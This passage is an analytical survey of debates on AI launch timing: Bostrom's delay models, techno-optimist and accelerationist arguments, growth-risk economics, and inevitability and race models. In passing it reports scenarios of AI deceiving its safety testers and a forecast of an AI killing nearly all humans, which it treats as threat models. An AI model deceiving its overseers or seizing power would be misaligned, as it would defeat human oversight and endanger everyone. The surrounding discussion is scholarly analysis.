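Very slow and very fast safety progress both favour an early launch. If progress is very slow, waiting adds too little safety to justify the deaths in the meantime. If it is very fast, a short wait removes nearly all the danger, so waiting longer gains little. Long delays make sense when progress is moderate, because the risk keeps falling but takes years to become small.

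Launching after a short delay can still be dangerous. In this model, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 19 per cent if it falls by 10 per cent a year, or to 32 per cent if it falls by 5 per cent a year. A person who maximises expected lifespan would accept those odds because they would lose more life than they saved by waiting longer.

Bostrom then adds other considerations one by one. For an initial risk of 50 per cent, the best delay changes like this:

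| Yearly fall in the risk | Lifespan only | With a 3% discount rate | And life twice as good afterwards | And extra years worth less the more one has |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Now | 29.1 years | Now | 4.4 years |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years |

Discounting the future generally favours a longer delay, because it reduces the value of the distant centuries that make the gamble attractive but barely changes how much the danger of dying soon counts. A better life after the launch favours a shorter delay, since people lose more by putting off something good. If the improvement is large enough, discounting becomes a reason to hurry, because impatient people want the better life to start. But even an infinitely good life afterwards would not justify every launch. With a 3 per cent discount rate and a risk that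 falls by 10 per cent a year, waiting would still be right whenever the risk is above about 34 per cent, because the chance of reaching that life matters most and waiting improves it.

The last column takes into account that most people wouldn't toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. Bostrom bases the strength of this reluctance on studies of how people value their health. Accounting for it lengthens the waits, but not by much.

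The top row, with safety progress of 1 per cent a year, varies most. Modest changes in preferences move the answer between now and 29 years from now. Nobody knows which row describes the world, because nobody can measure the risk or how quickly research lowers it. Bostrom's rate of safety progress is as much a guess as Jones's figure for the effectiveness of spending.

### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

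In a more elaborate version, Bostrom drops the assumption that safety improves steadily. Before AGI exists, safety researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess what AGI will be like. Once they have it, they can test it under controlled conditions and perhaps use it to help with their research. Bostrom therefore expects a burst of progress just after AGI becomes available. In his examples, the risk falls at an annual rate of 70 per cent for about four months, 25 per cent for the next year, 5 or 10 per cent for the five years after that, and then hardly at all.

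This is why the advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means getting to AGI quickly and then pausing before using it widely. In one example, AGI is five years away, the initial risk is 50 per cent, and research lowers that risk by 5 per cent a year until AGI arrives. The best pause is then 1.3 years, which is exactly when the burst ends. If people in the same example could have AGI today, they should take it at once and still pause for 1.3 years. They would launch five years sooner, but with a risk of about 26 per cent instead of 20 per cent.

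The advice to hurry now and pause later depends on an expected burst of safety progress during the pause. That burst might be smaller if a very capable system can mislead the people testing it, and it would not happen if competition forced the system's makers to skip the pause. Hurrying is therefore a poor plan for anyone who doubts that the pause will happen. Bostrom himself is cautious about the advice. He notes that any company's current lead is a matter of months, that a badly run pause could do more harm than good, and that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

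Safety tests can improve on a fixed launch date, but only if a bad result can stop the launch. Bostrom models a series of tests in which a system with a 30 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe fails 30 per cent of the time, and developers launch sooner after passes and later after failures. When AGI is five years off and research is making steady progress of 10 per cent a year, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 per cent. In some other examples, testing shortens the pause because good results give people enough confidence to go ahead.

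The old and the ill would want to launch sooner than a healthy 20-year-old because they may not live through a long delay. The poor would also want to launch sooner because they have less to lose. Bostrom argues that a society which gives extra weight to its worst-off members should therefore launch earlier than these averages suggest.

### Why the same person might want both

A person can think that superintelligence is worth a large risk and still want to spend heavily on reducing that risk, just as someone who agrees to a dangerous operation will still pay for a good surgeon.

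The assumption that AI could greatly extend people's lives makes Bostrom's gamble attractive, but it also makes safety more valuable. For a person with 40 years left and nothing to gain from AI, lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point adds 0.4 years of expected life. For a person who will live 1,400 years if all goes well, it adds 14 years, or 35 times as much.

Such a person should be reluctant to delay the launch. If the risk is 20 per cent, waiting a year shortens their expected life by about 27 years, because they might die before the launch comes. A delay is therefore worthwhile only if it lowers the risk by at least about 2 percentage points a year. Spending money on faster safety research doesn't shorten expected life in this way, so a society that cared only about its living members would probably give up a good deal of consumption for it before accepting a delay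 of many years.

Faster research would both shorten the best delay and lower the risk at launch. With an initial risk of 50 per cent, if research cuts the remaining risk by 50 per cent a year instead of 10, the best delay falls from 9.4 years to 3.9 and the risk at launch falls from about 19 per cent to about 3.

Suppose a single breakthrough lowers the initial risk from 50 to 30 per cent, but research afterwards keeps reducing it at the same rate of 10 per cent a year. The people in Bostrom's model would still wait until the risk reached 19 per cent, so the breakthrough would shorten their wait without making them safer. An earlier paper, Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021), similarly found that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk, because risks of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity and selfish people should accept larger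 ones.

### What people care about besides their own lifespan

The mathematician Olle Häggström had long admired Bostrom and was dismayed by the paper. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that it leaves out future generations. Saying that an analysis covers only one moral view, he argues, lets an author recommend something reckless and then disown it. He also thinks that most people want things the calculation ignores. Ask an ordinary person what chance of being killed in 2030 they would accept in exchange for living to 1,000, and he expects bafflement, not 95 per cent or even 1 per cent. (His further complaint, that nobody has asked for the public's consent, raises the separate matter of who should decide.)

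Bostrom has answered critics who made similar points. He thinks the person-affecting view may be part of the truth about ethics, though not the whole, and that philosophers can learn something by working out one part at a time. His papers on future generations worked out the opposite view. He also argues that governments behave more as if they cared about their present citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. They spend far more on services for people now than on, say, nuclear waste, and they leave large debts to their successors. He says that love for one's grandchildren is a reason to wait and love for one's grandparents is a reason to hurry, so the two may roughly cancel out.

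That last answer works only for relatives who are already alive. A woman alive today who hopes to have grandchildren has her own stake in humanity's survival, and the calculation leaves it out. Governments may care much less about future people than about present ones, but that still means giving future people some weight.

Even a little concern for later generations changes the results considerably. One reader of the paper tested this by supposing that people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely. With an initial risk of 50 per cent that falls by 10 per cent a year, they would wait nearly 20 years instead of 9.4, and the risk at launch would be about 6 per cent instead of 19. This is perhaps the most useful criticism of the paper, because the answer is much more cautious even with nearly all of Bostrom's assumptions left in place.

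### A chance that all die, or the certain death of most

The same commenter raised a more basic objection. According to a footnote in the paper, the probability of doom can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. So in the simple model, a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies is equivalent to the certain death of 97 per cent of people, with the remaining 3 per cent living for 1,400 years. Almost everybody would find a plan to kill 97 per cent of humanity monstrous. Yet on any view that gives future people some weight, the gamble is worse than the plan, because the surviving 3 per cent could have descendants, as in Parfit's comparison between the two nuclear wars.

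Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when life expectancy rises, and that he never meant to call a 97 per cent risk acceptable. His later models give lower figures, partly because they account for people's reluctance to gamble with their lives. He added that killing a randomly chosen part of the population may be wrong in a way that allowing technology to advance is not. The plan would also give a few people enormously long lives and kill the rest, and many people object to such unequal outcomes even if everyone had the same chance beforehand.

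The point about inequality is fair and does distinguish the two cases. The point about killing is weaker, because a company that launches a system it believes has a one-in-five chance of killing everyone is doing more than allowing progress to continue. The commenter's objection also applies to the later models, since they too sometimes imply that launching is worth a 20 per cent risk, and few people would agree to the certain death of 1.6 billion people so that the others could live longer.

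### Other ways to live longer

The surgery comparison works only if there is no other treatment. Several readers complained that the paper examines safety progress in great detail but never estimates the chance that ordinary medicine, or AI well short of superintelligence, will slow ageing within the next few decades. If either did, people could wait for a safer launch without most of them dying first.

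In Bostrom's calculations, the best length for a pause depends heavily on death rates. If AGI is available now with an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe, and that risk falls quickly for about a year and slowly after that, the best pause is about six years at today's death rates. If medicine had already brought death rates down to the level he expects from superintelligence, the best pause would be 18 years, or 34 for people who discount the future at 1.5 per cent a year instead of 3. A reliable treatment that was still some years away would have much the same effect, because people would expect to live long enough to receive it.

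Bostrom agrees that progress on ageing would be a good reason to wait longer, but says that progress has been slow so far. He thinks AI might speed it up before anyone builds superintelligence, and sees this as another reason to pause late rather than early. The same possibility could equally be a reason to build narrower AI systems first. A drug-discovery program that added 20 healthy years to everyone's life would provide part of the benefit with much less of the danger, and it would keep more people alive while researchers worked on the rest.

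## The techno-optimist case

Techno-optimism is the view that technological progress is the main source of human welfare and safety, and that people should not let fear of its risks slow it down. Most techno-optimists reject the premise of Bostrom's comparison with surgery, which is that superintelligence might well kill everyone. They argue that caution causes more deaths than it prevents, that wealth and experiment make societies safe, and that predictions of the end of the world are nearly always wrong.

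### The manifesto and its sources

The best-known statement of this case is *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* by Marc Andreessen (2023), who helped write an early web browser and now runs a venture capital firm that invests heavily in AI. He declares that more technology can solve any material problem, including problems that technology caused. He lists "existential risk", "sustainability" and "tech ethics" among the names for what he sees as a sixty-year campaign to demoralise people who build things. Rachyl Jones (2023) reported in *Fortune* that he thinks the human population could easily grow to 50 billion. 404 Media highlighted his claim that deaths a delayed AI could have prevented are "a form of murder".

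Andreessen asserts more than he argues, but his list of "patron saints" includes people who do make arguments, such as the physicist David Deutsch and two founders of effective accelerationism. Bertrand Russell, who signed the 1955 warning about hydrogen bombs, is also on the list.

Deutsch's *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) rests on two claims, that problems are inevitable and that they are soluble. He argues that only a lack of knowledge can stop people from achieving something the laws of physics allow. Nobody can predict what people will discover, so nobody can foresee every danger, and a civilisation that stops advancing will eventually meet one it cannot handle. Deutsch therefore dismisses as prophecy Rees's estimate that civilisation has even odds of surviving this century. But he does not promise that people will solve each problem in time, and he thinks many past societies died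 because they lacked knowledge they could have gained. His argument supports learning quickly, but it does not show that people will learn to control a dangerous technology before somebody builds it.

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, favours the fastest possible technological growth, above all in AI. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, a Twitter user called Beff Jezos announced it in May 2022. He was later identified as the physicist Guillaume Verdon. Beff Jezos and bayeslord set out its theory that July in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022). They write that matter tends to arrange itself in ways that capture more energy, and that life, intelligence and capitalism are examples. They also cite the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population adapts faster the more its members vary in fitness. Regulators, in their view, understand society only through crude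 models and suppress its variety to make it easier to control. The founders conclude that markets should be free to find uses for new technology, in keeping with "the will of the universe".

People can't derive what they should want from a tendency in physics. One reader of *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* imagined a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills that her nutrients return to the soil. The appeal to Fisher is more interesting, but it works for companies and not for humanity as a whole. Selection improves a population by eliminating the members that do badly, which requires others to carry on, and there is only one humanity.

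### Does caution kill?

The precautionary principle is the rule that serious possible harm justifies protective action before anyone has proved the harm. The mild form that governments adopted in Rio de Janeiro in 1992 only bars them from using scientific uncertainty as an excuse to postpone cost-effective protection. Stricter forms require anyone introducing something new to show first that it is safe.

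The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the strict form of the precautionary principle forbids every option. Approving a new drug might harm the patients who take it, and banning it might harm patients who would have recovered with it, so a regulator who must avoid all possible serious harm can neither approve nor ban the drug. Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they notice the danger of a new thing more readily than the danger of going without it.

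Andreessen's main example is nuclear power. Our World in Data, a research group based in Oxford, has estimated how many people die from accidents and air pollution for each terawatt-hour of electricity, which is about what 150,000 Europeans use in a year:

| Source | Deaths per terawatt-hour |
|---|---|
| Coal | 24.6 |
| Oil | 18.4 |
| Natural gas | 2.8 |
| Hydropower | 1.3 |
| Wind | 0.04 |
| Nuclear | 0.03 |
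| Solar | 0.02 |

The nuclear figure includes the Chernobyl and Fukushima disasters and is still about 800 times lower than the coal figure. When Germany closed reactors after Fukushima, it burned more fossil fuel instead. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that the extra pollution killed about 1,100 people a year.

Andreessen is right that fear of an unfamiliar danger can leave people exposed to a familiar and much larger one. But his claim that the precautionary principle was invented to stop nuclear power is doubtful. German officials developed the principle in the early 1970s largely to deal with air pollution, and high building costs also held reactors back.

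The lesson is harder to apply to a technology that might kill everyone. After Chernobyl, people could still count the dead, compare fuels and redesign reactors. A technology that could cause extinction may cause no deaths until the failure that kills everyone, leaving nobody to correct the death figures.

Delaying AI still means losing people it could have saved. About 62 million people die each year, a little under 0.8 per cent of humanity. Suppose superintelligence would end all death as soon as it arrived. Counting only lives, a year's delay would then be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than 0.8 percentage points. (Bostrom's 2026 paper assumes a higher death rate and counts years of life, which gives a threshold nearer 2 points.) So a fairly small gain in safety can justify waiting, even under this unrealistically favourable assumption about AI. If deaths from delay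 are a form of murder, so are the expected deaths from haste, which Andreessen doesn't count.

Sunstein himself would keep a narrow "anti-catastrophe principle" for the worst dangers. One reason is that people who postpone a technology can usually build it later, but they may be unable to recover if they build it too soon. Deaths that occur while people wait for the technology are also irreversible, so irreversibility alone does not determine whether to delay it.

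In 2004 the philosopher Max More proposed the "proactionary principle" as a replacement for the precautionary principle. It requires anyone who wants to restrict a technology to count what people would lose without it, and to keep the restriction in proportion to the size and likelihood of the harm. More ranks immediate threats above distant ones and well-established threats above uncertain ones, which counts against acting on extinction risks. But he also ranks irreversible harms above temporary ones, which counts in favour of acting. Someone who put the chance of extinction from AI at 10 per cent could accept the principle and still support strict limits on AI.

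### Does wealth bring safety?

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky compared two ways of dealing with danger. Anticipation means predicting particular dangers and guarding against each. Resilience is a general ability to cope with whatever happens. Wildavsky preferred resilience in most cases, because most predicted dangers never arrive, and money spent guarding against them is unavailable for unexpected ones. Societies become resilient by getting richer and learning from mistakes. He argued that people will not discover safer ways of doing things if they may not try anything until it has been proved safe.

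Two earthquakes in early 2010 illustrate how much wealth can help. Haiti's had a magnitude of 7.0 and killed at least 100,000 people. Chile's had a magnitude of 8.8, releasing about 500 times as much energy, and killed about 500 people. Chile was much richer, but it had also long required builders to design for earthquakes, so its wealth saved lives partly by paying for precautions.

Wildavsky accepted that anticipation works better when people can predict a danger and know how to prevent it. His case for learning from mistakes also assumes that someone survives each mistake, as the scientists who underestimated the Castle Bravo bomb did.

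### A model of growth and risk

Economists have since expressed the idea that richer is safer in mathematical models. Leopold Aschenbrenner drafted *Existential Risk and Growth* in 2019 and 2020, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) rebuilt it under the same title.

The argument starts with the hazard rate, the chance of an existential catastrophe per year. Adding it up over all future years gives the cumulative risk, X, and humanity's chance of never suffering such a catastrophe is e⁻ˣ. If the hazard rate never falls towards zero, X is infinite and catastrophe is certain eventually, at any speed of progress. If the rate falls quickly enough, X is finite, and moving through the dangerous stages faster makes it smaller. A stage with a risk of 0.1 per cent a year adds about 0.05 to X if it lasts 50 years and half that if it lasts 25. If progress stops at that stage, the 0.1 per cent annual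 risk continues for ever.

So far this gives no reason to expect the danger to fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore let people buy safety. The hazard rate becomes

δ = k × Aᵅ × xᵝ

A is the level of technology, which also sets maximum consumption, and x is the share of that maximum people actually consume. They give up the rest for safety, by paying for protection or doing without dangerous products. The constant k sets the general level of risk, α measures how quickly technology raises it, and β measures how strongly sacrifice lowers it.

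In the paper's example, α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and x stays the same, the risk doubles. If people instead keep their consumption at its old level, x halves, which cuts the doubled risk by a factor of four, to half its original level. People can therefore become safer without becoming poorer if they are willing to give up some of the gains from growth.

Rich people have more reason to give up consumption for safety, because another dollar of consumption adds little to their welfare and they have a better life to lose. As in Jones's models, risk aversion measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When it is above 1, the best policy eventually lowers the hazard rate, the risk of catastrophe at any given time, fast enough to give humanity a chance of lasting. When it is 1 or below, people keep putting too much weight on consumption over safety, and catastrophe is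 eventually certain.

In their illustration, Trammell and Aschenbrenner set risk aversion at 1.5, growth at 2 per cent a year and today's risk at about 0.1 per cent a year. Under the best policy, the risk rises for roughly another 25 years and then declines, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. Humanity's chance of surviving from now on is about 65 per cent, and a sudden ten-year jump in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 of a percentage point.

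There is some evidence that societies do behave this way. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) cites the growing share of income that people spend on health and the sharp rise in research on alternative energy.

The results support Andreessen less than they first appear to. In the long run the share of potential output that people consume falls by 1.2 per cent a year, halving about every 58 years, so eventually they give up most of what they could consume. Growth makes them safer largely because it brings severe regulation sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Andreessen's manifesto and say that their paper does not support the view that regulation should always be light.

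The decline is also slow. In the example, the hazard rate eventually falls by about 0.4 per cent a year. Thorstad thought an astronomical future would need a ten-thousandfold drop, which would take more than 2,000 years at that rate. For people now alive, the ten-year jump slightly raises the risk over the next 40 years, from about 5.9 to 6.2 per cent, because they would spend more of those years near the peak of the hazard rate. They would be richer, but the extra safety would go to later generations.

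### When faster growth makes things worse

The claim that stopping makes catastrophe certain depends on looking infinitely far ahead. A permanent risk of one in a million a year also leads to catastrophe eventually, but it takes a million years on average. If people could stop at a level of technology that safe, their prospects of survival would suffer little, though they would suffer a great deal from stopping today if the risk is really 0.1 per cent a year.

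The model also speeds up every technology together. But safety might improve on its own schedule, perhaps because institutions take time to mature. In one of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's examples, safety measures divide the risk by the square of the time that has passed. If dangerous technology grows like the square root of time, the cumulative risk is finite and humanity could survive. Speeding up that technology so that it grows faster than linearly makes the cumulative risk infinite and catastrophe certain. The paper therefore doesn't show that accelerating AI alone would make anyone safer.

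The argument also assumes that somebody sets sensible policy for everyone. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, note that a lack of coordination could prevent the decline in risk, and that the model describes an economy in which humans are still in charge. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 forum post about an early version of Aschenbrenner's model, similarly objected that countries build dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered, and may keep doing so however rich they become. The United States and the Soviet Union were richer in the 1980s than in the 1950s and had far more warheads.

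Thorstad had a different complaint about the 2020 draft. According to a forum summary of his paper, it treated consumption as the source of the danger, while the most worrying risks seem to come from new technology. The 2024 version makes risk depend on technology, and its authors think it avoids his criticism.

The most serious difficulty is that risk may come from inventing a technology, not from living with it afterwards. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this transition risk. If each of a series of dangerous experiments has a fixed chance of killing everyone, doing them twice as fast doubles the risk per year but halves the number of years, so the total risk stays the same. If rushing makes each experiment more dangerous, so that doubling the pace quadruples the risk per year, the total doubles. When all the risk is transition risk, the safest course is to stop experimenting.

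Policy can weaken this result. Monitoring sewage for new viruses protects against risks from many laboratories at once, so it becomes better value when more experiments run at the same time. Safety equipment that every laboratory must buy for itself doesn't have this advantage. The authors stress that their treatment of transition risk is far from complete.

In the December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically above zero and may well be high. If so, permanent stagnation is usually not the safest policy. But a government cannot tell from this result whether AI research is now moving faster or slower than the safest rate.

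*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) applies the same distinction to AI companies. Slower research exposes people to each generation of systems for longer, but it also gives safety researchers more time to work. The paper's reference scenario has a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If the extra work halved the hazard throughout and the exposure lasted no longer, that chance would fall to 50 per cent. Which effect is larger depends on how much safety researchers learn in a month, and nobody has measured that well.

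If superintelligence is a single step that either goes well or kills everyone, most of the techno-optimists' reasons for speed no longer apply. Growth cannot shorten people's exposure to a danger that lasts a day, and no one would be left to learn from a failure. People can only prepare beforehand, and wealth helps only if they spend it on preparing.

### The record of the doomsayers

In his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018), the psychologist Steven Pinker compared the fear of AI to the fear of the Y2K bug, a fault in how computers stored dates that many people expected to cause chaos on 1 January 2000. He also argued that constant warnings of doom do harm by making people fatalistic.

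Others have collected more examples. *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (Mueller, 2026) cites a British prime minister who said after the First World War that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. In 1979 the political scientist Hans Morgenthau thought that a nuclear world war was becoming unavoidable. Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* likens Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known AI pessimist, to Paul Ehrlich, whose predicted famines never came because agricultural efficiency tripled while the population doubled.

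Some of these cases are weaker than they look. The next war did come and killed tens of millions of people, though hardly any of them with the poison gas that had caused the alarm. Programmers spent years fixing the Y2K bug, which may partly explain why it did so little harm, although countries that did much less also had little trouble. Yudkowsky said that children conceived in 2022 had only "a fair chance" of living to see kindergarten, and they will not reach that age until about 2028.

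Rees predicted in 2002 that bioterrorism or a biological accident would cause a million casualties in a single event by the end of 2020, and Pinker later bet against him. Covid-19 caused far more than that, so who won the bet depends on whether the virus escaped from a laboratory, which is still in dispute.

Even a long run of failed warnings is weaker evidence against a moderate risk than people tend to assume. If each of twenty unrelated warnings had a 10 per cent chance of coming true, all twenty would fail about 12 per cent of the time. That record would be strong evidence against forecasters who were certain of disaster, but weak evidence against someone like Hubinger, who puts the chance of extinction a little above one in ten.

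The record of past predictions is also biased, because nobody would be alive to record a correct prediction of extinction, but this bias applies only to predictions that everyone would die. People would have survived the famines Ehrlich predicted and could have recorded them. The same is true of a technological disaster that killed a tenth of humanity, and none has ever happened. The bias also gives no reason to believe any particular warning. As *Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?* (2018) argues, past mistakes cannot settle whether AI is a serious risk, and people have to examine the case that it is.

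### Pinker and Alexander

In September 2026 Scott Alexander, annoyed by Pinker's posts about AI, challenged him to a public debate. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, saying that debates are a spectator sport, and repeated that most doom scenarios are "preposterous". He argued that an intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. In his view, intelligence is not a quantity of power that can simply be extended from animals to people to an all-knowing machine.

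In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) replied in October that he needed only the ordinary meaning of "intelligence". He argued that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that nobody has given a good reason why progress should stop just short of human ability. Different abilities also tend to improve together. The AI models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without special training.

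Alexander then turned the argument from failed predictions against Pinker. In 2022 Pinker doubted that larger models would stop making mistakes such as failing to add one trophy to two. GPT-4 could do that addition, and an OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. In 2023 Pinker pointed out that AI could not work out that someone alive in the morning and evening was also alive in the afternoon, and doubted that AI would improve exponentially.

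Pinker's long reply in November, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), opens with the ending of "AI 2027", a forecast that Alexander helped write. In that ending, an AI cures most diseases and ends poverty, then decides that people are in its way, kills nearly all of them with biological weapons and sends drones after the rest. Alexander gives such an outcome a chance of between one in five and one in three, which Pinker clearly thinks is absurd. According to *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satirical review of the exchange, Pinker calls such estimates "moods with decimal points".

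Alexander has the stronger argument about ability, and events have supported him. That doesn't mean a more capable AI would want to kill anyone or would succeed. Pinker's point about experiment is still useful, because an AI that has to test a weapon in the physical world is slower and easier to catch than one that can work everything out by thought. But an AI doesn't need to know everything to be dangerous, and current models have already broken into real computer systems.

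The two men are closer on policy than their tone suggests. Robbins observes that both think AI is dangerous and want to regulate it but not ban it. Pinker's scepticism is therefore poor support for Andreessen's view that any slowing of AI causes deaths.

### People who would welcome AI successors

A small minority would not mind if AI replaced humanity. Beff Jezos and bayeslord write that their movement has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" for intelligence, and that some of its members are post-humanists. Most of the universe's usable energy lies far from Earth, and they think minds will have to leave biology behind to reach it. They add that humans would never have existed if earlier species had been able to prevent their evolutionary offshoots. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist outside the movement, has also argued that people should welcome AI as humanity's successor.

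Not every accelerationist is indifferent to whether AI replaces humans. In Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*, a supporter expects people to move gradually into new physical forms and wants humans to settle the solar system first. A Business Insider headline, quoted in Language Log's *Effective X*, accuses the movement of not caring whether AI replaces humans.

Whether replacement would be good depends partly on whether the successors would be conscious. The founders reply that unconscious intelligence would lose to conscious intelligence in competition. They offer no evidence for this and assume that consciousness appears once intelligence is complex enough. If they are wrong, the result would be a future of capable machines without consciousness, which Bostrom counted as an existential catastrophe. Even if they are right, it would not follow that humans have to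 disappear, since people and conscious machines might live side by side.

### How far governments have listened

Techno-optimists have had the most success in the United States. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) reported that when Andreessen published his manifesto, he was due to speak at a Senate forum on AI eight days later. In January 2025 President Trump revoked his predecessor's order on AI safety. The next month Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. That May, Trump ordered the nuclear regulator to license reactors faster and to reconsider its radiation limits.

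Johnston (2026) writes in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* that by September 2026, several politicians and "even the White House itself" had accepted arguments for leaving AI unregulated. Johnston, a critic of the AI industry, attributes much of this to promotion by industry insiders. But politicians of both parties also responded quickly to Coxon's warning that month. And in July, the same administration had stopped federal funding for creating mirror organisms as a precaution, though nobody has made one yet.

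## The argument that dangerous technology is inevitable

If inevitabilists are right, the American ban on funding mirror organisms can only delay their creation, because somebody else will eventually make one. Inevitabilists say the same about AI with more confidence, since whoever has AI stands to gain far more from it. On this view, it hardly matters whether AI is a good gamble, because nobody can refuse to take it.

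### The case from Mechanize

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, set out the argument at length. They founded Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work, and their essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs there. They could still be right. Their argument has five steps:

1. Inventions appear soon after their prerequisites exist.
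2. Societies that have never met arrive at much the same inventions, because few solutions to a problem work well.
3. If a technology offers quick, overwhelming advantages that nothing else can provide, attempts to prevent it will fail.
4. AI that can fully replace human workers is such a technology.
5. Somebody will therefore build it, and the only choice is whether to hasten it or wait for others to do so.

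To support the claim about prerequisites, they cite inventors who arrived at the same idea separately. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France both worked out the modern way of smelting aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. They estimate that there was not enough computing power to train GPT-4 until about 2020. OpenAI trained it in 2022. They also compare societies that developed separately. When the Aztecs and the Spanish met in 1519, after more than 10,000 years apart, both had irrigation, money, tax officials and professional armies.

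Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that people have restricted some technologies. They reply that nuclear power was easy to restrict because coal and gas do the same job, whereas nuclear weapons had no substitute, and many countries built them. Human cloning is harder for them to explain, but they say it would take decades to give anyone an advantage and has been feasible for only about one generation.

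They argue that AI will replace workers, not just assist them, by comparing two ways of cleaning a room. A person with a vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, but a factory could make a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms at once. They expect the same to be true of almost every job, and they conclude that a country that refused such AI would fall far behind. Their essay is about work, not extinction, but if nobody can stop AI that replaces every worker, superintelligence would presumably be just as hard to stop.

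### Simultaneous discovery and the completion conjecture

The idea that inventions are inevitable is much older than AI. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 discoveries and inventions that different people had made independently. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) noted that many thinkers, including Friedrich Engels and Albert Einstein, had remarked on this pattern, so the idea is an example of repeated discovery too. Merton had earlier argued that it is the discoveries made only once that need a special explanation. *Classics in Historiography of Science* gives the example of Henry Cavendish, many of whose findings remained unknown after his death until other scientists made them again.

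Merton wrote that a discovery becomes "virtually inevitable" when two conditions are met: the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated, and a good number of investigators have turned their attention to the problem. Barnett and colleagues quote Merton on how common simultaneous discovery is, but their own account mentions only the first condition. The second matters here because funders and governments can influence what scientists work on. Several scientists who had hoped to make mirror bacteria turned away from the idea after studying the danger.

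Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, proposed a more careful version called the "technological completion conjecture". Under this conjecture, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases. If they neglect the direct route to a capability, they will find an indirect one, or general progress will make the direct route so easy that it takes very little effort.

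This claim is weaker than Mechanize's because it sets no date or order. Bostrom says it could be false if some technologies are physically possible but too difficult ever to develop, or if people could develop some technologies but never do. Even if the conjecture is true, people will not necessarily use every capability they have. Bostrom thinks the results may still depend on which technologies come first, laws and institutions, individual choices, and chance.

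### How competition forces a choice

Neither Merton nor Bostrom explains why people would adopt a technology they dislike. Allan Dafoe, who leads work on frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, offered an explanation in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. Historians who reject determinism often say that technology opens a door but doesn't force anyone through it. Dafoe answers that military and economic competition forces people through it. Most groups may ignore a new technology, but once one group gains an advantage from it, the others have to adopt it too or lose resources to that group.

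His main example is Japan. By Dafoe's account, the Tokugawa rulers gathered the country's gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns, until the Japanese had forgotten how. This lasted for about two centuries. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and cannon to demand trade, and promised to come back with more ships. Within about 15 years a revolution had brought in a government determined to learn all it could about Western industry.

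Japan gave up an important weapon for some two hundred years, much longer than most people who want to slow AI are asking for. But it could do so only while foreigners left it alone, which the sea made easier. A single country that renounced AI today would be similarly vulnerable to countries that had not. A worldwide agreement would remove that threat, but every country would have to keep to it.

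The pressure also varies. Dafoe thinks that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era. Milner and Solstad argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that countries adopt new technology partly to avoid attack or coercion, and that the structure of the international system affects how strongly they compete. If so, governments that reduced the threat they pose to one another would also reduce the pressure to adopt dangerous technology.

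### A race between two teams

Competition can also make a technology more dangerous than it needs to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which *n* teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works safely.

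A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. If the enmity is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if it is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

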